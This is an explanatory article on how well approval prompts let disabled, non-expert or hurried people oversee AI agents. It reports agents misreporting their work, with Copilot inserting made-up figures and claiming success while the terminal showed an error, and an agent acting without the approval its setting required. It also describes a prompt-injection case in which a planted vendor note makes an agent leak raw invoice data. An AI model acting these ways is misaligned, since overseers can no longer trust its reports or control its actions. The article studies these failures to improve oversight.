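# Human oversight of AI agents when the overseer has a disability, little expertise or little time

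## What an approval prompt asks of the person who answers it

Human oversight of AI agents means having a person check what an AI system does on someone's behalf, and stop or correct it when it goes wrong. An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions in software, such as running commands, sending messages, editing files or buying things. The overseer is the person who has to check those actions, often the user. Much of the checking happens through approval prompts, in which an agent asks for a yes or no before it takes a particular action. These prompts look a lot like the "are you sure?" messages (confirmation dialogs) that software has shown for decades.

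An overseer who is blind, knows little about the subject or has only ten seconds to spare usually gets the same prompt as everyone else. More people now face such prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of software developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said they used agents, as did 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

### How an agent acts

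An agent is built around a language model, which by itself can only produce text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine language models with ordinary software to call and execute external tools. A tool is any operation the model may invoke, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. To act, the model writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and the inputs, such as a file and an address to send it to. The surrounding software, called the harness, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step.

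The harness shows the approval prompt after the model proposes a tool call and before the call runs. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that applications show the call's inputs first to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. It does not prescribe a particular interface. It also requires applications to treat a tool's annotations of its behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a prompt that only repeats those annotations could mislead the person reading it.

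### Where a person can step in

An overseer can intervene before, during and after the work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it live and reviewed its output. The developers were heavy users, and 12 of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so their habits probably show oversight near its best.

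Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that the person gets different information depending on where the approval prompt is placed. Someone who approves a plan ("reconcile the invoices, then email the auditor") cannot catch a wrong address in a later call. If they approve every call instead, they see the address but may miss the one call that matters among hundreds.

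Watching an agent live demands continuous attention. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Operator also requests confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets the person answer yes or no to an action. It also has a separate "return of control" option, which lets the person change the inputs before the action runs. This suits an overseer who has spotted a wrong address and would rather fix it than reject the action and explain why.

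A stop button helps only while it can still prevent some harm. If an agent does something irreversible before it asks, Zhu and Cai count the exchange as notification rather than control.

Checking the result comes last, and it can reveal only actions that left a trace. For example, a coding agent may read a file of passwords and still produce good code. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

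Nobody can check everything, so *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the check to the harm an action could do. Logging an action and reviewing it later may be enough for low-risk navigation, while high-impact actions generally require a preview or explicit approval.

### The types of permission interface

Whether a prompt appears depends on how the interface lets the user tell the agent what it may do. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research proposals from 2024 to 2026 and tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They sorted the interfaces as follows.

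| Interface | What the user does | Proposals | Commercial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | States no permissions | 5 | ChatGPT agent mode |
| Natural language | Writes rules in ordinary sentences | 6 | none |
| Multiple selection | Picks from fixed options, such as always, once or never | 5 | Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT chat mode |
| Security labels | Marks information as public or private | 3 | none |
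| Structured rules | Builds rules from a set of actions and conditions | 2 | none |
| Arbitrary | Writes any policy, including program code | 1 | none |

(The column adds up to 22 because one proposal offers both natural language and multiple selection.) Proposals with no interface for permissions have an AI model predict suitable limits from the request and its context. The other types let the user set standing rules, which are permissions fixed in advance for a kind of action.

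Only three of the 21 proposals from researchers rely on the user to approve or reject actions as they come up, but four of the five commercial agents do so at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required the user to approve every action under a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance.

A setting that requires approval does not always produce a prompt. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval", but it sometimes created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail freely. These products change quickly, so these details may be out of date.

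### One prompt in five steps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Midway through the task, the agent opens a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. The overseer then sees a prompt to approve sending report.csv to the auditor. The right answer is no, even though the user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To reach that answer, the overseer has to complete five steps.

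**The person has to notice the prompt.** People hand work to an agent so they can do something else, and the request may well arrive while they are in another window or another room. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) distinguishes noticing a security message from paying attention to it long enough to process it. It cites an eye-tracking study in which most visitors to encrypted websites never looked for the lock icon. A dialog that blocks the whole screen is harder to miss than an icon, provided the person is at the screen and can see it.

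The overseer has to **get access to the prompt's content**, both the words and the buttons, whether as print, enlarged print, speech or braille. A screen reader, software that turns what is on screen into speech or braille one item after another, may announce only "button, button". The overseer then knows that there is a request but not what it is. Cranor has no separate step for access. She lists font size and format among the influences on attention, and disabilities among personal characteristics. Treating access as its own step keeps failures caused by a badly built prompt from being mistaken for user inattention.

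**The person has to understand the request.** "Send report.csv to the auditor" is easy to follow, but a coding agent might ask to run `git clean -fdx`, which deletes every file in a project folder that the version control system does not track. These can include private settings files that may have no other copy. A user without programming training would not understand the command, and some programmers would have to look up what the `x` does.

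**Judge it.** Understanding the words does not settle whether the action should happen. Hossain and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs to know what the user allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. A conventional prompt supplies part of the second and nothing of the rest. The overseer of the invoice task can read every word correctly and still have no reason to refuse, unless they remember their own instruction and open the file. (In the experiment, people with a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests.)

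The overseer must then **answer in time**, by pressing the right button before a limit such as a time-out or the end of an offer. They may press the wrong button by mistake. Answering also takes longer for someone who operates a computer with a single switch that steps through the controls one by one.

Information that helps an overseer understand a request can also slow the decision. When Hossain and colleagues added the exact inputs, the user's original instruction and a full log of events to the prompt, participants' comprehension rose from 57.1% to 76.7%, but the median decision time rose from 16.3 to 38.6 seconds. The added information is worth the extra time for an overseer with a minute to spare, but might not be for one with only twenty seconds.

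### Why the weakest step sets the limit

Suppose a harmful action goes ahead unless the overseer succeeds at all five steps. The chance of stopping it is then a product of conditional probabilities:

P(stopped) = P(notice) × P(access | notice) × P(understand | access) × P(judge correctly | understand) × P(answer in time | judge correctly)

The vertical bar means "given", and each factor covers only the cases in which every earlier step succeeded. With invented figures of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the product is about 0.43, so more than half of the harmful actions would go through even though every factor is at least 0.70.

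A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. Making the prompt impossible to miss would raise the first figure from 0.95 to 1, but the product only from 0.43 to 0.45. If every step except understanding were perfect, the product would still be only 0.70. If the prompt works badly with a screen reader, so that access falls to 0.20 for the people who use one, their product is about 0.10. Raising judgement from 0.80 to 1 would increase it only to 0.12.

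The result depends heavily on the assumption that the action goes ahead unless the overseer stops it. That assumption fits an agent that keeps working while someone watches, or a prompt that treats no answer as approval. Many prompts instead hold the action until someone answers, so an overseer who never notices the request blocks the harmful action by accident. If everyone who notices but then fails at access, understanding or judgement says yes, the same invented figures give a chance of blocking it of 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80), or about 0.53. Waiting for an answer keeps missed prompts and late answers from letting a harmful action through, but it also delays harmless actions. It does not help when the overseer answers promptly but wrongly.

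The formula also simplifies how people behave. Cranor warned against reading her framework, which builds on an earlier model of how people process warnings, as a strictly linear process, because people skip and repeat steps. An overseer may reach the judging step, find too little to go on, and go back to open the file. Another may refuse out of vague unease and happen to be right. The product is most useful for finding the step most likely to fail, and its exact value is not very reliable.

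An average access figure of 0.90 could mean that everyone fails one time in ten, or that one person in ten fails every time. In the second case, that person cannot oversee the agent through approval prompts at all.

### Who the overseers are

The official surveys show who would answer approval prompts if agents became ordinary consumer software. None of them counted users of agents, who may differ from the general population.

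About 1.3 billion people, 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Disability* (2023). Surveys with broader definitions find more. In the European Union, 23.9% of people aged 16 or over reported a long-standing limitation in their usual activities in 2024, and 6.7% called it severe, according to EPR's *Nearly a Quarter of People Aged 16 and Over in the EU*, which summarises data from the EU's statistical office. In the United States, more than one adult in four reported at least one of six functional limitations in 2022, according to County Health Rankings' *% Disability*. The most common, at 14%, was serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions. People need these abilities to understand and judge an approval prompt, so a prompt that works perfectly with a screen reader may still be too hard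 for people with this limitation to use.

Low literacy also limits who can answer an approval prompt. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that on average 26% of adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy in its latest adult skills survey, in 2022–23, with national shares ranging from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* puts the share at 31% when weak numeracy is also counted. Adults with this level of literacy typically struggle to follow simple instructions or to find a single explicitly stated fact in a short text, and even a good approval prompt requires the reader to find such a fact.

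Limits can be permanent, temporary or situational. A permanent limit, such as blindness, is present at every prompt. A temporary one lasts until, for example, a broken wrist heals or a newcomer learns the language. The survey's total includes people whom a language barrier kept out of the full test, and 31% of those people had education beyond secondary school. A situational limit comes from the moment, such as glare on a phone or a crying child. Expertise and time also depend on the situation. A programmer who reads shell commands with ease is a lay user when an agent proposes a tax filing. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adjusted how closely they watched their agents according to risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure, and several skipped the displayed reasoning because it took too long to read.

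These categories don't cleanly separate the person from the situation. The WHO describes disability as the result of an interaction between a health condition and personal and environmental factors. An approval prompt is part of the environment, so the same overseer may be able to answer one with labelled buttons and no deadline, but not one with unlabelled buttons or a short deadline.

One person often has several limits. Disability becomes more common with age, affecting 7.1% of Europeans aged 16 to 24 and 72.3% of those aged 85 and over, according to The Brussels Times' *Almost quarter of adults aged 16+ in EU living with disability*. The OECD found that 64% of adults with low skills are weak in both literacy and numeracy. Adults with low skills are also markedly less likely to report good health. A single limit can affect several steps in answering a prompt. For example, someone who reads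 through a magnifier sees only part of the prompt at once and needs longer to read it.

Because the factors are multiplied, these losses compound. In the invented example, the chance of stopping a harmful action was 0.43. For an older user with poor sight, access drops from 0.90 to 0.60 and that chance falls to 0.29. If the request also concerns something unfamiliar, understanding drops from 0.70 to 0.50 and the chance falls to 0.21. If the user also reads slowly and faces a deadline, the last factor drops from 0.90 to 0.60 and the chance falls to 0.14.

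## Reading prompts and checking results with a screen reader

Before a blind overseer can answer an approval prompt, the agent's interface has to describe the prompt to the browser or operating system, and the screen reader has to turn that description into speech or braille. A fault at any point can drop all or part of the prompt, and the overseer often can't tell that anything is missing.

### How a prompt becomes speech

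On a web page, a screen reader normally works from the accessibility tree, a simplified version of the page that the browser builds from the page's code, rather than from the picture on the screen. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, each object in the tree can have a name, a description, a role (what kind of thing it is) and a state. A well-built approval button might have the role "button" and the name "Approve sending report.csv". If the button is just a green tick with no name, the screen reader can announce only its role, so the overseer hears "button".

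web.dev's *The Accessibility Tree* compares the tree to a web page from the 1990s, with a few images, lots of links and perhaps a field and a button. Anything the designer expressed only through layout or colour, such as a red border around the risky option, is missing from it.

The overseer also has to learn that the prompt has appeared. One way to alert them is to move keyboard focus, the place where the next keystroke takes effect, to the prompt. Chromium's *Accessibility Overview* explains that when focus moves to a text field, a screen reader may announce the field's name and value and a magnifier may zoom to it. Screen readers therefore announce a dialog that takes focus. But the dialog also interrupts the overseer, who may answer it by accident if they are typing.

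An agent can instead add its request to a chat panel and leave focus where it was. Success criterion 4.1.3 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible websites, covers changes of this sort. W3C, which publishes the guidelines, defines a status message in *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* as a change that tells the user about the result of an action, an application's waiting state, the progress of a process or an error, without moving focus or otherwise changing the context. The page's code must mark such a message so that assistive technology can announce it. Developers usually do this with a role such as "status" for routine updates or "alert" for errors and warnings.

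On a plain reading of 4.1.3, "Waiting for your approval" is a status message, but the Approve and Deny buttons that appear below it may not be. W3C gives the example of a survey that adds new questions after an unhappy answer. The new questions are not status messages, and announcing them is good practice but not required. The criterion also doesn't require developers to write a waiting message. So an agent could meet 4.1.3 and still place two buttons at the bottom of a long chat without announcing them.

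Small coding choices also change what people hear. If only the number in "3 items" counts as new text, a screen reader may say only "three". When the word "busy" disappears, a sighted user can see that the work has ended, but a blind user may hear nothing. However, W3C warns that an application that announces too much can become too "chatty" to use.

A screen reader reads even a perfectly coded prompt one item at a time. A sighted overseer can glance back and forth between the file name and the recipient, while a listener has to remember the first or go back for it. This matters most when the meaning depends on how the parts relate. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) cites a study of online charts in which screen reader users took 211% more time and were 61% less accurate than other participants. Charts are a hard case, but a proposed edit to several files presents some of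 the same difficulty.

### Why text in a terminal can be unreadable

Many coding agents run in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Terminal text doesn't necessarily suit a screen reader, though sighted developers tend to assume it does. GitHub (2025), which hosts software projects, found this when it reworked its own command-line tool. It explains that terminal output has no hidden markup, so assistive technology gets a grid of characters and has to infer the structure.

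Older command-line programs print each result below the last one, so a screen reader can read them in order. Newer ones often draw anywhere in the window and keep redrawing it. An undated post, xogium.me's *The text mode lie*, describes the result in Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent. To update a timer, the program moves the cursor to the timer, writes the new time and moves the cursor back. A sighted user just sees the number change, but a screen reader that follows the cursor reads out whatever text it lands on, so the user hears the elapsed time and scraps of old conversation while trying to type. In a long conversation, one typed character could take up to ten seconds to appear, and pasting text could crash the screen reader.

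That is one person's account, but GitHub ran into a similar problem. Its tool showed progress by redrawing the screen with different braille characters, which speech software handled badly. GitHub replaced the animation with fixed text such as "Working…". Full-screen text programs can also be usable. According to xogium.me, the Linux tool menuconfig works well because its cursor stays on a single vertical list.

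Criterion 4.1.3 offers terminal developers little guidance because it covers only content written in markup languages such as HTML. According to ETSI's *Apply SC 4.1.3 Status Messages to native code in software*, a W3C task force concluded that it could not widen that scope. The task force instead drafted a note, recorded in W3C minutes (2024), acknowledging that users of other software have the same need.

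### What changed in Claude Code

A developer can fix some accessibility problems without changing the underlying model, as Anthropic partly did with its coding agent, Claude Code. In March 2026, Hinderer complained in *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue* that the agent drew its own cursor instead of using the terminal's. Screen readers could not easily track this cursor, so people editing an instruction didn't know where they were in the text. Three earlier reports had been closed and locked. After a fourth report and a call for supporters to comment, version 2.1.84 fixed the cursor for typing. In menus, it still sat at the bottom of the screen rather than on the selected item, according to Hinderer's follow-up, *Claude Code not using the native terminal's cursor* (2026).

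Approval prompts in Claude Code are menus. A blind user at that point could write an instruction properly and still not know which answer was highlighted. In the discussion under Hinderer's post, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, described a similar problem during login. They couldn't tell which option they were choosing and happened to get the right one.

Later in 2026 Anthropic added a screen reader mode, available from version 2.1.181. Anthropic's documentation and its *Use Claude Code CLI with a screen reader* describe how the mode changes a prompt.

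| Part of the prompt | Standard terminal interface | Screen reader mode |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that an answer is needed | Visual, with an optional bell | Terminal bell |
| Start of the request | Visual layout | The label "Permission Required:" |
| Choices | A highlight that the arrow keys move | Numbered lines, or a typed y or n |
| Proposed file edit | Visual display of the changes | Plain lines marked + or - |
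| Progress | Animation that redraws | Fixed text |

Typing a number lets the user choose without relying on a highlight they can't see. If the number isn't on the list, Claude Code announces the valid range and lets the user try again. It still accepts a number typed by mistake if that number is on the list.

The mode also announces once when the overseer switches permission modes with a keyboard shortcut, for instance to one that accepts edits without asking. It doesn't announce a switch made by typed command, so an overseer who hears no prompts might not know whether the agent has made no edits or has stopped asking about them.

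Claude Code's screen reader mode doesn't turn on automatically when a screen reader is running, so people have to find out that it exists. The terminal bell rings for an approval prompt, when the agent finishes a reply, and when a tool finishes after more than five seconds, so the overseer can't tell from the sound alone that the agent is waiting for approval. Some terminals turn the bell off by default, and Claude Code's usual setup command silences it in Apple's terminal, except in screen reader mode.

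Anthropic built the mode with screen reader users but reports no test of how well people answer prompts with it. The changes should help users notice a prompt, reach it and press the right key. They help much less with understanding, because the user still has to listen to all 300 lines of a 300-line edit.

### Supervising Copilot by ear

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, followed 16 people, 13 of them blind and three with low vision, as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. After a tutorial, each participant spent about an hour on one of four tasks, such as extending a chat program or repairing a calculator. They then used Copilot in their own work for two weeks and kept a diary, and 15 returned for a final interview.

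Copilot's chat panel had three modes. Ask mode answered questions and needed explicit confirmation before it changed a file. Edit mode applied changes to files directly. Agent mode planned a series of steps, edited files and ran commands.

Participants spent an average of 11.7 minutes of the task reviewing Copilot's output, more than on any other activity, and 7.5 minutes writing and setting up their instructions. Only one of the 16 met every requirement of their task. Sighted engineers who tried the tasks beforehand did much better, but they were professionals with more than five years' experience, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of blindness alone.

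Agent mode was the most popular choice in that first session. Two weeks later, 12 of 15 participants said they often used Ask mode, compared with 10 for Agent mode and 5 for Edit mode. The first session's count was of uses and the later one was of people, so the size of the shift towards Ask mode is uncertain, but the interviews support its direction. One man rarely used Edit or Agent mode because he was never sure he had checked every change. Another let Agent mode write code but ran the commands himself, in a terminal he knew. A third participant avoided Agent mode for reasons unrelated to oversight, because it was slow and used up his quota.

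Much of the difficulty was in finding out what had changed. Copilot's comparison view mixed unchanged, deleted and added lines, which one participant had to remember as he heard them. Another lost count of the blocks he had left to review. The editor played different sounds for different kinds of change, which some people came to like and others kept mixing up. A plain-text "accessible view" was easier to move around in, but one participant found that it gave the changed code but not the names of the affected files. Without the file name, an overseer can't tell whether a new line is in a test or in a live payment system.

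One participant found the interface of Cline, a different coding assistant, hard to read with a screen reader. He often accepted its suggestions automatically, then read the files and tested the code, which made it harder to notice what had changed. A record of those sessions would show repeated approvals, although he had not reviewed the edits first. His later checks could catch code that failed, but would be less likely to catch a working change he hadn't asked for.

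Participants also had trouble telling when Copilot needed their input. When Agent mode needed permission to run a command, it announced "Action required: Run command in terminal" and then went back to repeating "Progress". One participant asked whether he was supposed to run the command now, and what the command was. Another, tired of the interruptions, tried to ignore Copilot's sounds while he did other work, so he risked missing a real request.

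The interviewer told participants what was happening when they asked, and one replied, "You are my accessibility feature." So the sessions probably understate how often people would get stuck when working alone. In one case, the chat showed a success message while the terminal showed an error, and the participant checked the terminal only after the interviewer noticed. In two other cases, Copilot put made-up figures into a report in place of the real results.

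Participants still valued the tool. It let several of them build visual interfaces, which they had found difficult or impossible before. Blind programmers would lose this ability if they were told to avoid agents until review works properly.

### Choices that the agent makes silently

Unlike the Copilot users, who knew there were edits to review, participants in a field study reported in *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) often didn't know there had been anything to decide. One participant asked a browser agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several products tied for the lowest price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the other flavours or their better ratings.

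Four blind or low-vision people used the agent, which ran on GPT-4, for a week and gave it 638 queries. Leaving out greetings, questions and impossible requests, 576 were feasible tasks. The agent declared 484 of them complete, and annotators judged that 189 actually were, or 39%. The other 295 broke down as follows:

- 113 were plain failures, such as adding the "cheapest" item to the cart without sorting by price.
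- 107 lacked a detail that the agent should have asked for, such as a travel date.
- 75 had several options that fitted the request equally well.

The 39% figure may be too harsh, because some users would have been happy with whichever bottle arrived. More worryingly, the interviews afterwards showed that in 95% of the ambiguous situations discussed, participants had not realised that other options existed. Peng and colleagues don't say how many situations that covers, and there were only four participants, so the figure is best read as "nearly always". The same participants completed 40% of the interview tasks with the agent and 25% with a screen reader alone, and worked about five times faster with the agent.

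In response, Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that tries to pause when the user has a choice to make. It uses the user's command, the current page and the actions so far to decide when to pause. At each step, it first separates out critical actions, which involve the user's preferences or reveal information needed to tell whether a choice exists.

The model then writes itself questions about possible ambiguity and answers each one "yes", "no", "unanswerable and proceed" or "not important and proceed". A single "yes" sets an indicator A(*i*) to 1. A second indicator, I(*i*), is 1 if the agent has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. The decision rule is:

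- If a critical action remains, carry it out.
- If A(*i*) = 1 and I(*i*) = 1, pause and ask the user.
- If A(*i*) = 1 and I(*i*) = 0, gather more details.
- If A(*i*) = 0, continue.

For the sparkling water, sorting by price is critical because only then can the agent see that several products have the same price, so A becomes 1. If the agent hasn't yet recorded the flavours and ratings, I is 0 and the agent collects them. It then pauses, plays a distinct tone and builds a small form with labelled options and headings that a screen reader can jump between.

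The rule checks for missing preferences, not for danger. In the earlier invoice example, the planted instruction stated clearly which file to send and to whom, so a check like Morae's could easily let it through.

Peng and colleagues tested the pausing on 128 field-study tasks with an unclear preference and 128 without one. They compared the system with OpenAI's Operator and with three simpler versions that used the same model, GPT-4o. The first version was simply told to pause when preferences were unclear, the second wrote its questions only at the start, and the third wrote new questions at each step but did no planning.

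| Method | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Share of pauses that were correct | Share of needed pauses made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Questions at the start | 32.3% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Questions at each step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

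Morae did best where the user had a choice to make, but clearly worse than Operator where the user had no choice to make. Overall, the two were close, at 55.2% and 53.1%. Morae missed three in ten of the pauses that were needed, and about four in ten of the pauses it made were unnecessary or badly timed.

Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and the original agent on shopping, calendar and document tasks. They completed 5.5 tasks on average with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the original. They also made more choices that matched their preferences (4.0, against 3.0 and 1.9). All ten preferred Morae, although tasks took 129 seconds with it and 87 with Operator. The researchers drew the tasks from their own test set, where half the tasks contained an unclear preference. This probably favoured Morae, which was built to ask. One participant was comfortable with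 fewer pauses and wanted users to be able to set how often the agent pauses.

Operator ran a browser on a remote computer and showed the user a stream of screenshots, which have no accessibility tree. Participants found it hard to check the outcome for themselves. Operator's "watch mode" would therefore leave a blind overseer with little besides the agent's own text updates.

Agents now finish far more web tasks than GPT-4o or the Operator of early 2025 did, so the success rates are a poor guide to current products. Finishing more tasks doesn't show whether newer agents tell the user about the other flavours. Patapati offers some later evidence from a benchmark of 225 tasks, 43 of which require the agent to stop for confirmation, for example before it presses a payment button. The best model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, passed 44% of a 25-task sample. This is weak evidence about the best agents,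 because Patapati tested only Google's lighter Flash models and the benchmark accepts only one recorded route per task. The study also had no blind participants.

### Checking whether the work was done

Blind computer users already have habits for catching errors. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) contains 40.4 hours of recordings of eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows, such as adding a pan to a shopping cart or making a chart. Blind and low-vision participants often followed what the researchers call a "verify-before-commit" routine, in which they waited for the screen reader to finish and then repeated the action to confirm its outcome. Sighted participants rarely repeated actions because they could see the result.

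Working carefully took blind and low-vision participants longer. They averaged 211 seconds per task and succeeded on about 85% of tasks, while sighted participants averaged 92 seconds and succeeded on 99%. Part of the time difference may come from the set-up, because all eight blind and low-vision participants worked over a remote connection, while five of the sighted participants sat at the machine. However, the researchers had checked that delays did not meaningfully affect use.

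An agent removes some of what this routine relies on. The user no longer performs the action, so they can't learn by repeating it, and repeating an agent's payment or email would be a bad way to check it. Someone watching the screen can follow the agent's pointer, but a screen reader user has no equivalent unless the agent announces its steps or works in ways they recognise.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested whether agents could work under the same constraints as their users. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, completed 78.3% of the tasks normally, 41.7% with only a keyboard and 28.3% with the screen magnified to 150%. The keyboard-only agent still received pictures of the whole screen, so the test covered blind users' input methods but not working from a screen reader's speech. The agent often completed every intermediate step but stopped before pressing "Save" or "Submit". This mistake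 is awkward for a blind overseer because the blind participants relied on hearing a confirmation such as "Saved".

Some blind users check what they can't see by comparing answers from several models, according to studies of other AI tools that Chen and colleagues review. In one study of apps that describe a scene, people sometimes got useful information from a poor description, and their trust did not always match its accuracy. Six of the Copilot participants asked the assistant to check or explain its own work. Asking a second model helps when the two fail in different ways, but the same assistant may well repeat its mistake. The scene-description studies concern answers, which a person can ignore, but an agent may already have acted by the time its user gets a second opinion.

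### Low vision and deafness

Magnification, unlike speech, can push even a clear prompt in the far corner out of view. At 150% in each direction, the screen shows about 44% of its normal area (1/1.5²), and at 400% it shows about 6%. Deque University's *4.1.3 Status Changes (AA)* gives this as a reason to code new information as a status message, though the message helps only if the person's assistive technology presents it. Moving focus to the prompt can also bring it into the magnifier's view.

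The user's settings determine the terminal's background colour, so an agent that chooses text colours without regard to those settings can produce text that is hard to see. GitHub limited its tool to the 16 basic colours that most terminals let people change. Claude Code has a separate setting that keeps the cursor visible for screen magnifiers.

There is little evidence on low-vision overseers. Three of the 16 Copilot participants had low vision, and the Morae study reported results for blind and low-vision users together. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues excluded their one participant who used both a magnifier and a screen reader from the analysis of human behaviour. Their 28.3% result describes an agent using a magnifier and should not be treated as a measure of people.

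The Copilot, Morae and A11y-CUA studies did not examine deaf overseers, so they leave open how deafness affects approvals. A deaf person who reads the screen easily can use an ordinary written prompt, but a bell or tone won't alert them to it. Someone who is both deaf and blind needs to receive the prompt through braille or touch. Claude Code's plain-text mode suits braille displays, but its attention signal is still the terminal bell. One Morae participant suggested adding vibration.

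### Accessibility as an alignment problem

Better labels and announcements can't help much if the agent has already made the important choice. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use cases like this to argue that accessibility is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. In their view, developers usually assume that users can check an output quickly, undo mistakes easily and see the same surroundings as the agent. Blind users often can't, so an agent tuned to sighted users' tolerance for error will be too confident and will act too readily.

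They want developers to change what agents aim for and what counts as success. For instance, an agent reading a medicine label would be judged on whether it got the dose right and whether it declined to answer when the photograph was blurred. Reading most of the words correctly would not be enough. When unsure, the agent would ask for another photograph or refer the user to a pharmacist. The developer would also monitor the agent after release, since users may not notice when it gets worse.

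The evidence comes from a review of 417 publications, from which Hu and colleagues extracted 778 instances of tasks that blind people need help with. Of these, 253 concern moving around safely and 293 concern reading, including 100 about using websites and other interfaces. The review shows a wide range of needs but not how often agents fail at these tasks, because the instances are tasks that researchers wrote about, not observed failures. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that published tasks may underrepresent what people do outside research, and that their framework still needs testing in long-term use.

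One objection is that more capable general agents will solve the problem anyway. Hu and colleagues reply that an agent can become good at many tasks and remain unreliable for people who can't check it, and that greater confidence may make this worse. The experiments partly support both views. Capability clearly helps. With only a keyboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 41.7% of the A11y-CUA tasks, while the weaker Qwen3-VL completed none. Operator was the best of the five at tasks with no choice to make, and it made more of the needed pauses than any of the simpler versions of Morae. But it still missed about four needed pauses in ten, and Morae did better by looking for choices explicitly. Those are old systems, so a much better agent might close the gap without special design, though nobody has yet shown that with blind users.

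The other objection is that this is a matter for interface designers, which seems right for many of the failures above. Claude Code became easier to use when Anthropic changed how it printed text, and fixing Copilot's confusing "Progress" announcements didn't require a new model either. Hu and colleagues are more persuasive about decisions made before the interface has anything to display. For example, if an agent never records that three other products cost the same, a screen reader can't announce it.

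## Judging a request without the relevant expertise

Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to add a photo gallery to the shop's website, and the agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives this command as an example of a request that looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The shop owner may not know what the words mean, what the command will do, or whether that fits the job.

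### Three gaps in one short command

The words are the easiest part to explain. A user without professional training in programming may not know that `python3` runs a program written in Python, or that `setup.py` is the file that holds the program. One plain sentence would explain both: "Run the program in the file setup.py."

That sentence doesn't tell anyone what the program will do. The program might install the software that displays the photos or send the shop's customer list to a stranger, and the prompt would look the same in both cases. Even a professional programmer couldn't tell which without opening the file, and reading it may not be enough to tell, because the program may download more code when it runs.

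Suppose the programmer does read it and finds that it installs an image library and changes the settings that load whenever the user opens a terminal. The programmer now knows what it does, but not whether the job calls for it. A gallery plausibly needs the library. Whether it needs the new settings depends on how the website works and what the owner wanted, and the owner knows what they wanted better than any programmer does.

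Two of the five steps in answering an agent's request for approval are understanding it and judging it. The overseer has to understand what the words mean and what the action would do, then judge whether the action fits the task. Plain language helps mainly with understanding the words.

### Words that people could read but not apply

Research on phone permissions gave an early measure of how much simple wording helps. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions when they installed an app. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know the page listed any.

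Few people understood the permissions even when the researchers displayed them. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 3% got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. Of all the answers, 53% included at least one correct option. Many people therefore had a rough idea of a permission but got its limits wrong.

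Simple wording caused some of these mistakes. Android put the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents correctly chose "Place phone calls", but 32% thought the app could charge their credit card. One interviewee said they knew "the face value of the words" but not what they meant technically.

Felt and colleagues also asked the 25 laboratory participants whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. One man who got it wrong had some experience of Android development, but he didn't know that texting had its own permission and assumed that other permissions covered it. To work out what an app couldn't do, a user needed to know which of Android's 134 permissions it lacked. The overseer of a coding agent has a harder version of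 this problem, because nobody can list everything a shell command might do.

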